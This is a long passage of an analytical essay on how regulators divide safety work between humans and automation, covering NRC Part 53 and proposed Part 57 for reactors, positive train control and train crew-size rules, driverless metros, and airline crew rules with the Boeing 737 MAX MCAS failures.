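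The last criterion concerns defence in depth, the practice of providing several independent layers of protection in case one is weaker than expected. A plant fails this criterion if its assessments identify an important human action that it needs as one of those layers. NuScale's two ways of adding water show how a design might credit no operator action in a design-basis accident and still not meet the criterion. Whether it did would depend on whether the NRC considered those actions necessary for adequate defence in depth or merely helpful.

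### Sorting two plants

Two invented plants show how the criteria work. After shutdown, a reactor's heat output falls roughly as

P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × t^(−0.2),

where P₀ is full power and t is the time in seconds. Adding this up from the moment of shutdown gives the total heat released by time t, which is 0.0825 × P₀ × t^0.8.

A graphite plant that produces 10 megawatts of heat at full power and has 10 tonnes of graphite in its core loses 100 kilowatts through the vessel wall to the surrounding air, even with every pump stopped. The fuel's heat output falls to that level about 3.5 hours after shutdown. By then the fuel has released about 1.57 gigajoules, of which 1.25 have escaped. The remaining 0.32 gigajoules warm the graphite by less than 20 °C, and after that the core cools.

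A 200-megawatt "tank plant" has an emergency condenser in a tank holding 140 tonnes of water. Each tonne absorbs about 2.6 gigajoules as it warms and boils away. Over three days the fuel releases about 353 gigajoules, enough to boil off 136 tonnes. The reactor is still producing about 1.1 megawatts of heat at that point, so a worker has to refill the tank. Operators can also close the condenser's steam valve from the control room.

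| Criterion in section 53.800 | Graphite plant | Tank plant |
|---|---|---|
| Meets safety limits without credited human action | Yes, the graphite absorbs the excess heat | No, somebody must refill the tank |
| Risk assessment needs no human action | Yes, provided it also covers faults such as a blocked air path | No, for events that last longer than three days |
| Function allocation gives people no credited action | Yes, physics removes the heat | No, cooling after day three is a worker's task |
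| Human error cannot disable the safety features | Yes, no control can stop the heat from escaping | No, an operator can close the steam valve |
| Defence in depth needs no important human action | Yes, if the assessments find none | No, refilling is one |

The tank plant's designers could move it into the other class by adding an air-cooled condenser that can remove 1.1 megawatts, which would make refilling unnecessary, and an interlock that keeps the steam valve open whenever the condenser is needed. The reactor would be no smaller, and its fuel would be just as radioactive. Its safety would then depend on a clear air path and a working interlock, and therefore on the people who inspect and maintain them. The criterion on human error has to cover these people as well as the operators, because otherwise the redesign would only shift the credited human action from operation to maintenance.

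### Who runs a self-reliant plant

A self-reliant plant still has operators, known in Part 53 as generally licensed reactor operators, and only they may manipulate its controls. A general licence covers everybody who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not examine each person or issue individual licences. The plant's owner trains and tests the operators under programmes that the NRC approves along with the plant's operating licence.

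Section 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), requires every applicant in either class to list the plant's safety functions and show how it assigns each one to human action, automation, active safety features, passive features or inherent characteristics. NRC reviewers already looked for this allocation under NUREG-0711, but under Part 53 it also helps determine the plant's class and the kind of licence its operators need.

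A staffing plan replaces the table. The owner of an interaction-dependent plant must propose the number of operators, their positions and their qualifications, and support the proposal with human factors analyses. For a self-reliant plant, the plan must provide enough generally licensed operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and ensure that somebody is responsible for the plant at all times. Both kinds of plan must cover supporting work such as maintenance, radiation protection, firefighting and security. They must also give the shift access to an engineer who knows the plant and has a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. This preserves the purpose of the shift technical adviser but does not require the engineer to be in the control room. Once the NRC has approved the plan, the owner must maintain that staffing.

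Compliance with the plan is harder to check than compliance with the table. An inspector can count the people in a control room, but judging whether a crew suits an unfamiliar design takes expertise, and the applicant will usually know more about the design than the reviewer does. The table was still no better for a new design, because its exact number wasn't based on any analysis of that design.

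Part 53 still applies several lessons from Three Mile Island. A self-reliant plant must display its safety status, directly indicate the position of important valves, and have instruments that monitor the state of the core. Its operators must be able to receive plant data, send maintenance staff promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan. They must also be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". The wording does not require that location to be a control room beside the reactor.

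Operators must monitor these reactors continually even though nobody has to act, I think because the safety analysis might be wrong. An unexpected leak or a mistake in the calculations would first appear as a reading that does not fit. But this is an extreme case of the vigilance problem, because a well-designed plant may give its operators no such reading in an entire career. It would therefore be a mistake to count the operator as a strong extra layer of protection. The requirement is still easier to defend than it would be for a driver at speed, since the plant should stay safe while the operator works out what is happening.

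Automation also gains some authority. In load following, a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. The older rules in section 50.54 do not permit this. Section 53.740, *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), permits it if an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system that trips earlier than the safety analysis requires can immediately refuse a demand that might threaten safe operation. Any one of these is enough, so an automated system may be the only safeguard able to refuse. A licensed person must otherwise watch the plant whenever somebody operates equipment that might affect its power, but that duty does not apply during load following. Refusing a demand is a sensible task for automation because the limits are known in advance and the safe response is not to comply.

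The rule leaves people to make the decisions that nobody could specify in advance. In an emergency, a generally licensed operator may approve a departure from the licence conditions, as a senior operator may at a conventional plant. A generally licensed operator must also directly supervise changes to the core, with no other duties at the time, except during refuelling at plants that can refuel while running.

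### The proposal for microreactors

The NRC wants to go further for the smallest plants. The NRC (2026) announced a proposed Part 57 on 24 April and published it a week later as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The reactors it covers would produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. A manufacturer might build and fuel one in a factory, then deliver it to a remote community, a military base or an industrial site. The NRC would not expect to station a full-time inspector at such a plant, and its proposed rules on fuel inventories provide for sites with no staff.

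A reactor would have to meet two entry criteria. For one of them, the applicant must show that an accident would give a member of the public no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The comparable figure for siting a large power reactor is 25 rem. The calculation assumes that the person is where the dose outside the site would be highest and takes no protective action, that the weather disperses the release poorly, and that one piece of safety equipment has failed.

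Applicants could analyze either a maximum hypothetical accident or a maximum credible accident. The hypothetical accident assumes a release at least as large as any the plant could produce, even if no real accident could cause it. If the dose from even this exaggerated release stays below 1 rem, an operator's mistake can hardly change the result. The credible accident leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions, so the applicant has to justify the omissions with more analysis, and someone has to decide which operator mistakes are credible.

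The other entry criterion is a limit of 10 metric tons on the thorium, uranium and plutonium in the reactor, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. A large American reactor contains roughly 80 to 100 metric tons of uranium. The limit is meant to restrict both how much material could be released and how much heat must be removed after shutdown, but there is no direct limit on power.

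Part 57 would also have two classes of facility. A facility would be operator-dependent if operators had to act to keep the dose within 1 rem, and those operators would need individual licences. Otherwise it would be operator-independent, and a general licence would be enough. This test is simpler than the five criteria in Part 53, and it does not itself cover whether an operator could cause an accident. The NRC addresses that elsewhere in the proposal, where an operator-independent plant would need a control room designed to modern human factors principles only at locations where a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose over the limit.

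The requirements for generally licensed operators would also be lighter. They would need no medical examination, since the NRC does not expect them to perform any safety function. The owner would design their training from an analysis of the job. The training programme would not need NRC approval beforehand, but NRC inspectors could check it. The owner would also set and mark the examinations, using NRC-approved methods. Operators would no longer have to take separate operating tests every year and written tests every two years. The owner would not need a full simulator of the plant and could train people on a partial simulator or on the reactor itself. The owner would also run its own programme to keep operators in practice, which would replace the requirement to work a fixed number of shifts each quarter. The NRC would receive a list of operators once a year and could bar individuals from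 the work.

Much of this makes sense given the limited role, since somebody whose main task is to watch data and send a technician does not need the training of a TMI-2 operator. I am less sure that such a person can do without regular practice. The NRC notes that very long periods may pass before anybody has to move the reactivity controls by hand, and it would keep the general licence in force throughout. Bainbridge expected skill to fade in those conditions, and an operator who uses the controls for the first time in years will probably do so because something unexpected has happened.

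Fitness for duty is another problem at a remote plant with a handful of staff. Colleagues normally watch one another for signs of impairment, but the NRC's proposal cites research on groupthink, the reluctance of people in close, isolated groups to challenge one another. Members of a small crew may also easily predict who will face the next "random" drug test. The NRC therefore suggests that people elsewhere might watch the crew by video, and it would require plants too small for unpredictable testing to pool their workers with those of other companies for the tests.

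Some owners could write their own fitness programme instead. The preamble would allow this if the plant needs no operator action to keep the dose within 1 rem "or" if no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above that limit. Read literally, a plant that needs no operator action would qualify even if a drunk operator could cause an accident there. Requiring both conditions would be an easy improvement. The NRC asked the public how to judge whether an error is credible, and whether other criteria would be better.

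### Running reactors from a distance

Part 57 would define three terms that were rarely needed in the older rules for power reactors. Remote monitoring means observing plant data from outside the site boundary without taking any action to control the reactor. Remote operation means commanding and controlling the reactor from outside that boundary. Autonomous operation means performing operational and safety functions, both normally and in accidents, without relying on human intervention, outside commands or active input from a control system. Part 57 would also change the definition of a control room so that it could be located away from the plant. A remote operator would not need the radiation protection that General Design Criterion 19 requires, but would depend on a communications link.

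If the plant is truly operator-independent, a broken link should not endanger the public, because the reactor must stay within the dose limit whether or not anyone can communicate with it. Wrong data are a harder problem because the remote operator has no other source of information. A false command is worse still, since an analysis of credible human errors may not cover an intruder who deliberately sends several harmful commands in the worst order. The proposed cybersecurity rules would match the level of protection to the consequences of an attack, which makes sense only if the analysis of consequences includes such commands.

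Remote operation also lets one person oversee many reactors. The blogger genathekernel expects in *NRC Part 57* that a single licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet with nobody on site. The proposal would set no ratio of operators to reactors. Each owner would submit a staffing plan based on human factors analysis, and the approved plan would become part of the plant's licence.

A rough calculation shows what such a plan should examine. Suppose that each reactor produces one alert every ten days and that an alert takes half an hour to deal with. An operator with 20 reactors receives two alerts a day and is busy for an hour. If alerts arrive independently, the chance that another comes in during a given half-hour of work is

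1 − e^(−(2/24) × 0.5) ≈ 4 percent.

These figures imply a light workload for an operator overseeing 20 reactors, unless many alerts arrive at once. That could happen because the reactors would be of the same design and might share software and a network or be hit by the same storm. If one cause set off an alert at all 20, the operator would have ten hours of work at once and would not reach the last reactor for most of a shift. NuScale addressed this problem for twelve units in one building through trials with several reactors in trouble at the same time. A remote fleet would need similar trials, including one in which the communications link fails, and its owner would have to show that every reactor would stay safe until the operator could attend to it.

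The NRC expects remote and autonomous operation to be "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC". The definitions in its proposal already provide for both, but the NRC still asked whether to allow them at all for low-consequence plants, and what further requirements and guidance its reviewers would need.

### The arguments over Part 57

The main argument in favour is that rules should match the hazard. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's new office for advanced reactors, compared the risk to that of research and test reactors in Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. Universities have run such reactors for decades, some of them in populated areas, and the NRC already applies a 1 rem criterion to them. A second argument is that employing four licensed people on every shift might cost more than a small reactor earns. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that "regulatory uncertainty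 is capital risk", and the agency hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application.

The NRC estimates the net saving to industry and itself at $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Both figures assume 2,235 applicants over 40 years, or about 56 a year, and most of the saving comes from avoided exemption requests. The estimate reflects the NRC's hopes more than likely savings, because no market for microreactors on that scale exists yet.

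Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes the technical premise. He has argued that passive safety features may fail in an extreme event such as an earthquake, flood or wildfire, because the event changes the conditions they depend on. He has also cited NuScale's boron problem as a case in which passive cooling could make an accident worse. The entry criterion partly addresses his objection, since the applicant has to assume damage to the barriers around the fuel and still stay below 1 rem. This safeguard is strong if the applicant analyzes a maximum hypothetical accident, but weaker for a maximum credible one, because the applicant might dismiss the kind of event Lyman describes as not credible.

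A related rule has raised a dispute over who checks the analysis. In October 2026 the NRC finalized the rule, which lets commercial applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactors demonstrated under the Departments of Energy and War. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* listed the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies from Oregon and New York among the sceptics. Opponents argued that the rule might bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data could be classified, and that military projects might accept different risks. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that no safety requirement had changed. Under a similar provision in Part 57, an applicant could refer to either department's authorization of a tested reactor.

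The reply depends on the NRC having enough experienced reviewers. FedScoop reported unusually high staff losses and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. For a plant without credited operators, I would take this objection most seriously, because the reviewers may be the last people outside the company with a good chance of finding a design mistake. A conventional reactor also has a trained crew, who may catch a mistake that the designers and reviewers missed.

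Some in the industry object that the proposal is too strict. At public meetings in July 2025, several participants asked the NRC to drop the fuel limit and rely on the dose criterion alone. Under the limit, a design with more fuel would have to use another part of the rules even if it kept the dose below 1 rem. The NRC defends the limit as an additional layer of protection, but it also invited proposals for a performance-based alternative. The industry is right that fuel weight is a crude measure of danger, but anybody can check it, whereas the dose figure depends on a long chain of assumptions.

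Comments on Part 57, the proposed microreactor rule, closed on 15 June 2026, and Executive Order 14300 required a final rule by 23 November. Part 57 was still a proposal in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described the rule on demonstration data as the first major reactor rule completed under the order. Part 53 is already law, so a developer can apply for a self-reliant plant with generally licensed operators whatever happens to Part 57.

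### Artificial intelligence at the controls

Reactors designed to be safe without operator action don't require artificial intelligence. Their safety case rests mainly on physics and simple protective equipment, and Part 57's definition of autonomous operation excludes reliance on active input from a control system. A reactor that cools itself by conduction would easily fit that definition, but one that stayed safe only because a machine-learning program kept adjusting its valves apparently would not.

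The NRC treats AI separately. Its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 sets out a provisional scale of autonomy. At the lower levels, a machine assists or augments human decisions. At higher levels, the machine makes decisions under human supervision, and at the top level it does so without human intervention. The scale resembles the SAE levels for cars, and the vigilance problem affects people supervising either kind of system.

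In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators do not rule out AI, but they advise developers to weigh a system's autonomy against the consequences of its failure, and to start from established engineering principles because standards for AI in nuclear plants are still immature. The failure rate of a learned component is hard to quantify, so a developer would do better to limit what the component can do and surround it with conventional protection. The principles also cover human factors, including the division of work between staff and the AI system.

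Load following under Part 53 is a fairly safe first use for AI. An AI system could propose changes in output to match demand on the grid, and a simple protection system could block any that exceeded fixed limits. If the AI failed, the plant would lose some revenue. Using AI to diagnose an accident and choose the response would be much harder to justify, because an operator would have only a few minutes to check its advice.

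## Train crews and automatic train protection

Stopping a train usually makes it safe. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, but a train stopped on protected track can normally wait while somebody works out what went wrong. Engineers can therefore build a system that overrides a driver's mistake just by braking. Regulators can also require a second crew member to catch the mistake. American law now requires both on much of the railway network, though the evidence for automatic braking is far stronger than for the second crew member.

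### Chatsworth and positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the engineer (driver) had been texting despite a ban on phones in the cab. He sent his last message 22 seconds before the impact and never applied the brakes. The conductor was riding in the passenger cars, away from the controls.

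The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law within five weeks. It required positive train control on main lines with regular passenger service and on the big freight railways' main lines that carried cargoes toxic to inhale. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excess speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. Congress set a 2015 deadline and later postponed it. The railways finished the work on about 57,500 miles of route in December 2020.

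An onboard computer stores a map of the track with its gradients and speed limits. It works out the train's position from satellite navigation and the rotation of the wheels, and receives signals, switch positions and limits on movement by radio. From these it continually calculates how far the train needs to stop. Take a freight train at 50 mph, or 22.4 metres per second, whose brakes need 20 seconds to build up and then slow it by 0.15 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

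d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 22.4 × 20 + 22.4² / (2 × 0.15) ≈ 2,100 metres.

On a 1 percent downgrade, gravity cancels about two-thirds of the braking and the stopping distance grows to more than 5,000 metres, so a computer with the wrong gradient would brake far too late. The screen in the cab warns the engineer before the last point where braking will still work. The computer applies the brakes and stops the train only if the engineer does not slow it in time. The NTSB concluded that this system would have prevented the Chatsworth collision.

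Under positive train control, the engineer drives and the computer monitors, the reverse of a supervised automated car. This avoids the problem of keeping a human monitor vigilant. The NTSB has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969, with over 300 deaths, that such a system could have prevented. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. The system also misses some hazards, such as a car stuck on a level crossing.

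### Rules for the engineer

A reliable safeguard can make the person it protects less careful. The federal design criteria for the cab display, in Appendix E to Part 236 of the railway regulations, address this risk. The display must give the engineer active tasks, show what the automation has done and why, warn the engineer before action is needed, and avoid distraction. Designers must consider making the engineer start the train's movements and stay actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Crootof and colleagues present these rules as a model, but a display that meets them can still become one more screen to look at, as some railway workers complained during the later dispute over crew size.

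Railways certify their own engineers under federal rules, whereas the NRC itself examines each reactor operator. An engineer's certificate lasts at most three years and requires tests of vision, hearing, knowledge and train handling. The railway must also observe each engineer at work every year. An engineer who passes a stop signal loses the certificate, normally for a month after a first offence.

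An alerter checks that the engineer is responsive. If it detects no activity at the controls for a set time, it sounds and flashes a warning, then stops the train unless the engineer responds. The set time in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, so the train covers two-thirds of a mile in either case. An alerter works well when an engineer has collapsed but much less well when one is texting, because pressing a reset button takes almost no attention.

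To reduce fatigue, the hours-of-service law limits train crews to 12 hours on duty at a time and 276 hours a month, with at least 10 undisturbed hours off between shifts.

### Lac-Mégantic

The campaign for a second crew member gained force after an accident involving an unattended train. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and tested them, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so it could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. He then left for a hotel. After a fire on the lead locomotive, firefighters shut down its engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled about seven miles into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

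Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the train had needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes. It identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including weak safety management by the company and poor oversight by the government. It could not conclude that having a one-person crew had contributed to the accident. A second person might have questioned the test or helped to set more brakes, but might equally have accepted the result and left.

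Within three weeks of the accident, Canada required at least two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods and banned leaving such trains unattended on a main track. The ban addressed the accident much more directly than the crew requirement did. The disaster is good evidence that a stopped train isn't always safe, but weak evidence about crew size. Prosecutors charged the engineer and two colleagues with criminal negligence, and a jury acquitted all three in 2018.

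### The American dispute over crew size

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Today the engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the crew and the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble. No federal rule required a second crew member when the Lac-Mégantic disaster prompted the Federal Railroad Administration to consider such a rule. An advisory group of railways, unions and others failed to agree, and in March 2016 the agency proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous than two-person crews.

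In May 2019 the FRA withdrew the proposal for lack of evidence and declared that states could not set crew sizes either. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the withdrawal aside in 2021. According to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, the court held that the agency had gone from proposing a minimum of two people to imposing a maximum of one. The judges objected to the ban on state rules and to how the agency had handled safety concerns, but they did not find that two people were safer.

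The FRA tried again in 2022 and issued a final rule in April 2024. The union campaign for the rule had gained attention after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 (Reuters, *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, 2026). That train had three people on board, and an overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment.

The rule requires two crew members by default but allows one-person crews after either notice to the FRA or its approval. Small and regional railways can continue one-person operations that are at least two years old, or start new ones without hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA, adopt certain operating rules and fit an alerter. The alerter stops the train if the engineer collapses, which would otherwise be a job for the second crew member. The largest railways, and any railway that wants to start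 carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must submit a risk assessment showing that the operation would be at least as safe as with two.

Railways and trade groups challenged the rule, but the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld it two to one in August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with successfully defending a rule the previous administration had written. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no decision on that request, and the rule remained in force.

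### What evidence each side had

The FRA noted that the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, and that some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long. It also cited failures and outages of positive train control, and six research reports on crews' mental workload and teamwork. More than 98.5 percent of the about 13,500 public comments supported the proposal. In one account, a child on the track did not react to the horn or bell, and the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to wave the child away.

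In dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch replied that the agency had not connected the rise in accidents to crew size. The agency's evidence on longer trains came from a study of 2008 to 2017, and it had found the same six reports insufficient in 2019. It also named no accident that a one-person crew had caused. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argued that one-person crews had operated safely. But the railways had no good evidence that one person was as safe as two, and the majority noted that the railways had not shown crew size to be irrelevant.

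Accident figures could hardly have settled whether one person is enough. Suppose that trains with two people have one serious accident every 10 million miles and that removing one person raises the rate by half. A standard test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need about 290 million miles of one-person operation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. At 5 million miles a year, that would take almost 60 years. The same arithmetic weakens the exception for existing operations, because two years without a serious accident is almost no evidence that one person is enough. A small railway that runs 100,000 miles a year has a 98 percent chance of such a record at the lower accident rate and a 97 percent chance at the higher one.

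With so little data, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA would not require a second person without evidence that one-person crews were harmful. By 2024 it wanted evidence of safety before it would let the largest railways run with one person. The Eleventh Circuit accepted the later approach because serious accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and it quoted an earlier judicial opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The court reviewed the rule under a very deferential standard, so its decision establishes that the agency acted reasonably, but not how much safety the second person adds.

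The FRA's cost estimate is harder to defend. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, and it left out the second person's wages because the largest railways already used two-person crews. In its 2016 analysis, it had counted the savings that railways would lose if they could not switch to one-person crews. The rule prevents more than a few accidents only if some railways would otherwise switch, and in that case the extra wages they pay are a cost of the rule.

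The benefit also depends on where the second person is and what that person does. The Eleventh Circuit reads the rule as not requiring both crew members to be in the controlling cab, so a train staffed like the one at Chatsworth would apparently comply. Even a conductor in the cab may fail to help. Near Goodwell, Oklahoma, in 2012, a freight engineer with failing eyesight ran past several signals and hit another train, killing three people. The NTSB found that the conductor had disengaged from his duties. Adding a person on the assumption that the pair will catch each other's mistakes is the MABA-MABA trap. The case for a conductor is stronger for tasks the train's automation cannot do, such as setting hand brakes, separating cars to clear a blocked crossing, or telling firefighters what the train is carrying.

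### Metros without drivers

Lille opened a metro without drivers in 1983, and many cities have followed. Railway engineers use five grades of automation to describe how work is divided between staff and automatic systems.

| Grade | How the train runs | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver controls it by sight, without automatic protection | Driver |
| 1 | A driver controls it, and automatic protection enforces signals and speed limits | Driver |
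| 2 | It drives itself between stations | Driver in the cab, who starts it, watches the track and handles faults |
| 3 | It needs nobody at the front | Attendant, who may work the doors and help in an emergency |
| 4 | It runs, opens its doors and responds to emergencies automatically | Nobody required |

An American freight train with positive train control is closest to grade 1. Grades 3 and 4 come under IEC 62267, a 2009 international safety standard for urban trains on track separated from other traffic. The standard identifies hazards that arise when no driver is watching, such as a person on the track, a passenger caught in a door or smoke in a carriage, and sets out possible safeguards. A hazard analysis of the particular line determines which safeguards are used.

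The supplier and the operator assemble a safety case, independent assessors check it, and a public authority decides whether the metro line may open. For the most critical functions, such as keeping trains apart, European standards require fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about one in 11,000 years of continuous running. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate in trials, so the safety case relies on analysis of the design, duplicated equipment and tightly controlled software development.

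The design of the line removes much of the driver's work. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and vehicles off the track, so there is seldom an obstacle to recognise. Platform doors stop passengers from falling in front of the train. A driver is a poor substitute for these doors, because a train entering a station at 60 km/h and braking at 1.2 m/s² needs about 116 metres to stop, plus 25 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even an alert driver would hit somebody who fell 100 metres ahead. Some lines have no platform doors and must protect passengers in another way. Nuremberg, for example, uses sensors that detect a person on the track and stop approaching trains.

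The remaining work passes to sensors and to staff elsewhere. Interlocks prevent a train from leaving with its doors open. People in a control centre watch cameras, speak to passengers over an intercom, cut the power and send colleagues to a stranded train. They usually have time to think, because the automatic protection has already dealt with the immediate danger. In some emergencies, though, a train should keep moving. If there is a fire on board, for example, it normally continues to the next station, where passengers can escape more easily than from a tunnel.

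This arrangement fails if the designers overlook a fault. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the protection system did not detect that the train was moving backwards. A driver would probably have noticed at once, though perhaps too late to stop before the buffers.

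Freight trains can also run without crews where the surroundings allow it. Since 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron ore trains with nobody on board through the sparsely populated Pilbara region of Western Australia. It owns the railway and supervises the trains from Perth. The American network has roughly 200,000 level crossings, and many of its lines pass through towns. Automating the driving there would leave the crossings open and the track unfenced, so a railway would have to change much more than its trains before running them with nobody on board.

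## Airline pilots: the two-pilot rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

A train in trouble can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. American law sets the minimum number of pilots, requires workload tests for each type of aircraft, and lets the captain break rules in an emergency. These measures did not prevent the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had wrongly predicted how pilots would respond when one of the aircraft's systems malfunctioned.

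### How the law sets the crew

Section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines to fly with at least two pilots, one designated as pilot in command (the captain) and the other as second in command. Another section requires both to stay at their stations en route, except for short breaks or when a relief pilot takes over. For smaller commercial operators, the eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

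Each type of airliner must also pass a workload test. Section 25.1523, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given each member's workload and how easily they can reach and use the controls. An appendix, *Criteria for determining minimum flight crew* (2011), lists the work to assess: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, managing the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also covers how far automation can isolate a failure without the crew's help.

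This test allows smaller crews as aircraft change. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), covers modifications that reduce the crew of an aircraft already in service. Airliners once carried a flight engineer to manage the engines and systems, but in 1981 a presidential task force accepted that new types of airliner could fly safely with two pilots.

An airliner that passed the workload test with one pilot would still need two under section 121.385. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the workload test to account for a pilot becoming incapacitated, but only if the operating rules require at least two pilots. If regulators dropped the two-pilot minimum, that criterion would no longer apply as written, even though a pilot's collapse would be far more dangerous with nobody else on board to take over.

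### The captain's emergency authority

Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. Airline captains may likewise depart from the airline rules in an emergency, but must report each departure within ten days of returning to their home base. A reactor's senior operator may depart from the licence only when no equally protective lawful action is apparent. Pilots probably have more freedom because they may have only seconds to decide.

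In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese below 3,000 feet over New York and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The airline had written its checklist for this failure for use at high altitude, and the first officer got through only about a third of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit long before the checklist called for it, then landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The captain's freedom to depart from the procedure mattered, as did having a first officer to try restarting the engines while the captain flew.

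### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabilizer only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches. To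 prevent further movement by MCAS, pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing first designed MCAS for higher speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer moves at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the full movement takes just over nine seconds. A pilot who reacts after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo, while one who takes ten has the whole 2.5. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual with the FAA's agreement, so pilots had little chance to learn this beforehand.

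### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be. By the usual convention, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one may occur no more than once in a billion and must not result from any single fault. Boeing expected pilots to correct an unintended activation promptly, so it could let MCAS depend on a single sensor. Reactor regulators would call the pilots' response a credited human action.

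If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, MCAS would activate wrongly 30 times a year at the highest rate allowed for a major failure. Even if 99 percent of crews recovered, the fleet would have a crash about every three years. To keep crashes down to one per billion flight hours, crews could fail only once in 10,000 activations. Demonstrating that in a simulator would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

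The NTSB's report describes the expected response as "immediate" and gives no figure in seconds. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

### The two crashes

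On 28 October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides showed different values. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta with manual trim and reported the display and warning problems to an engineer.

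The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their displays. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

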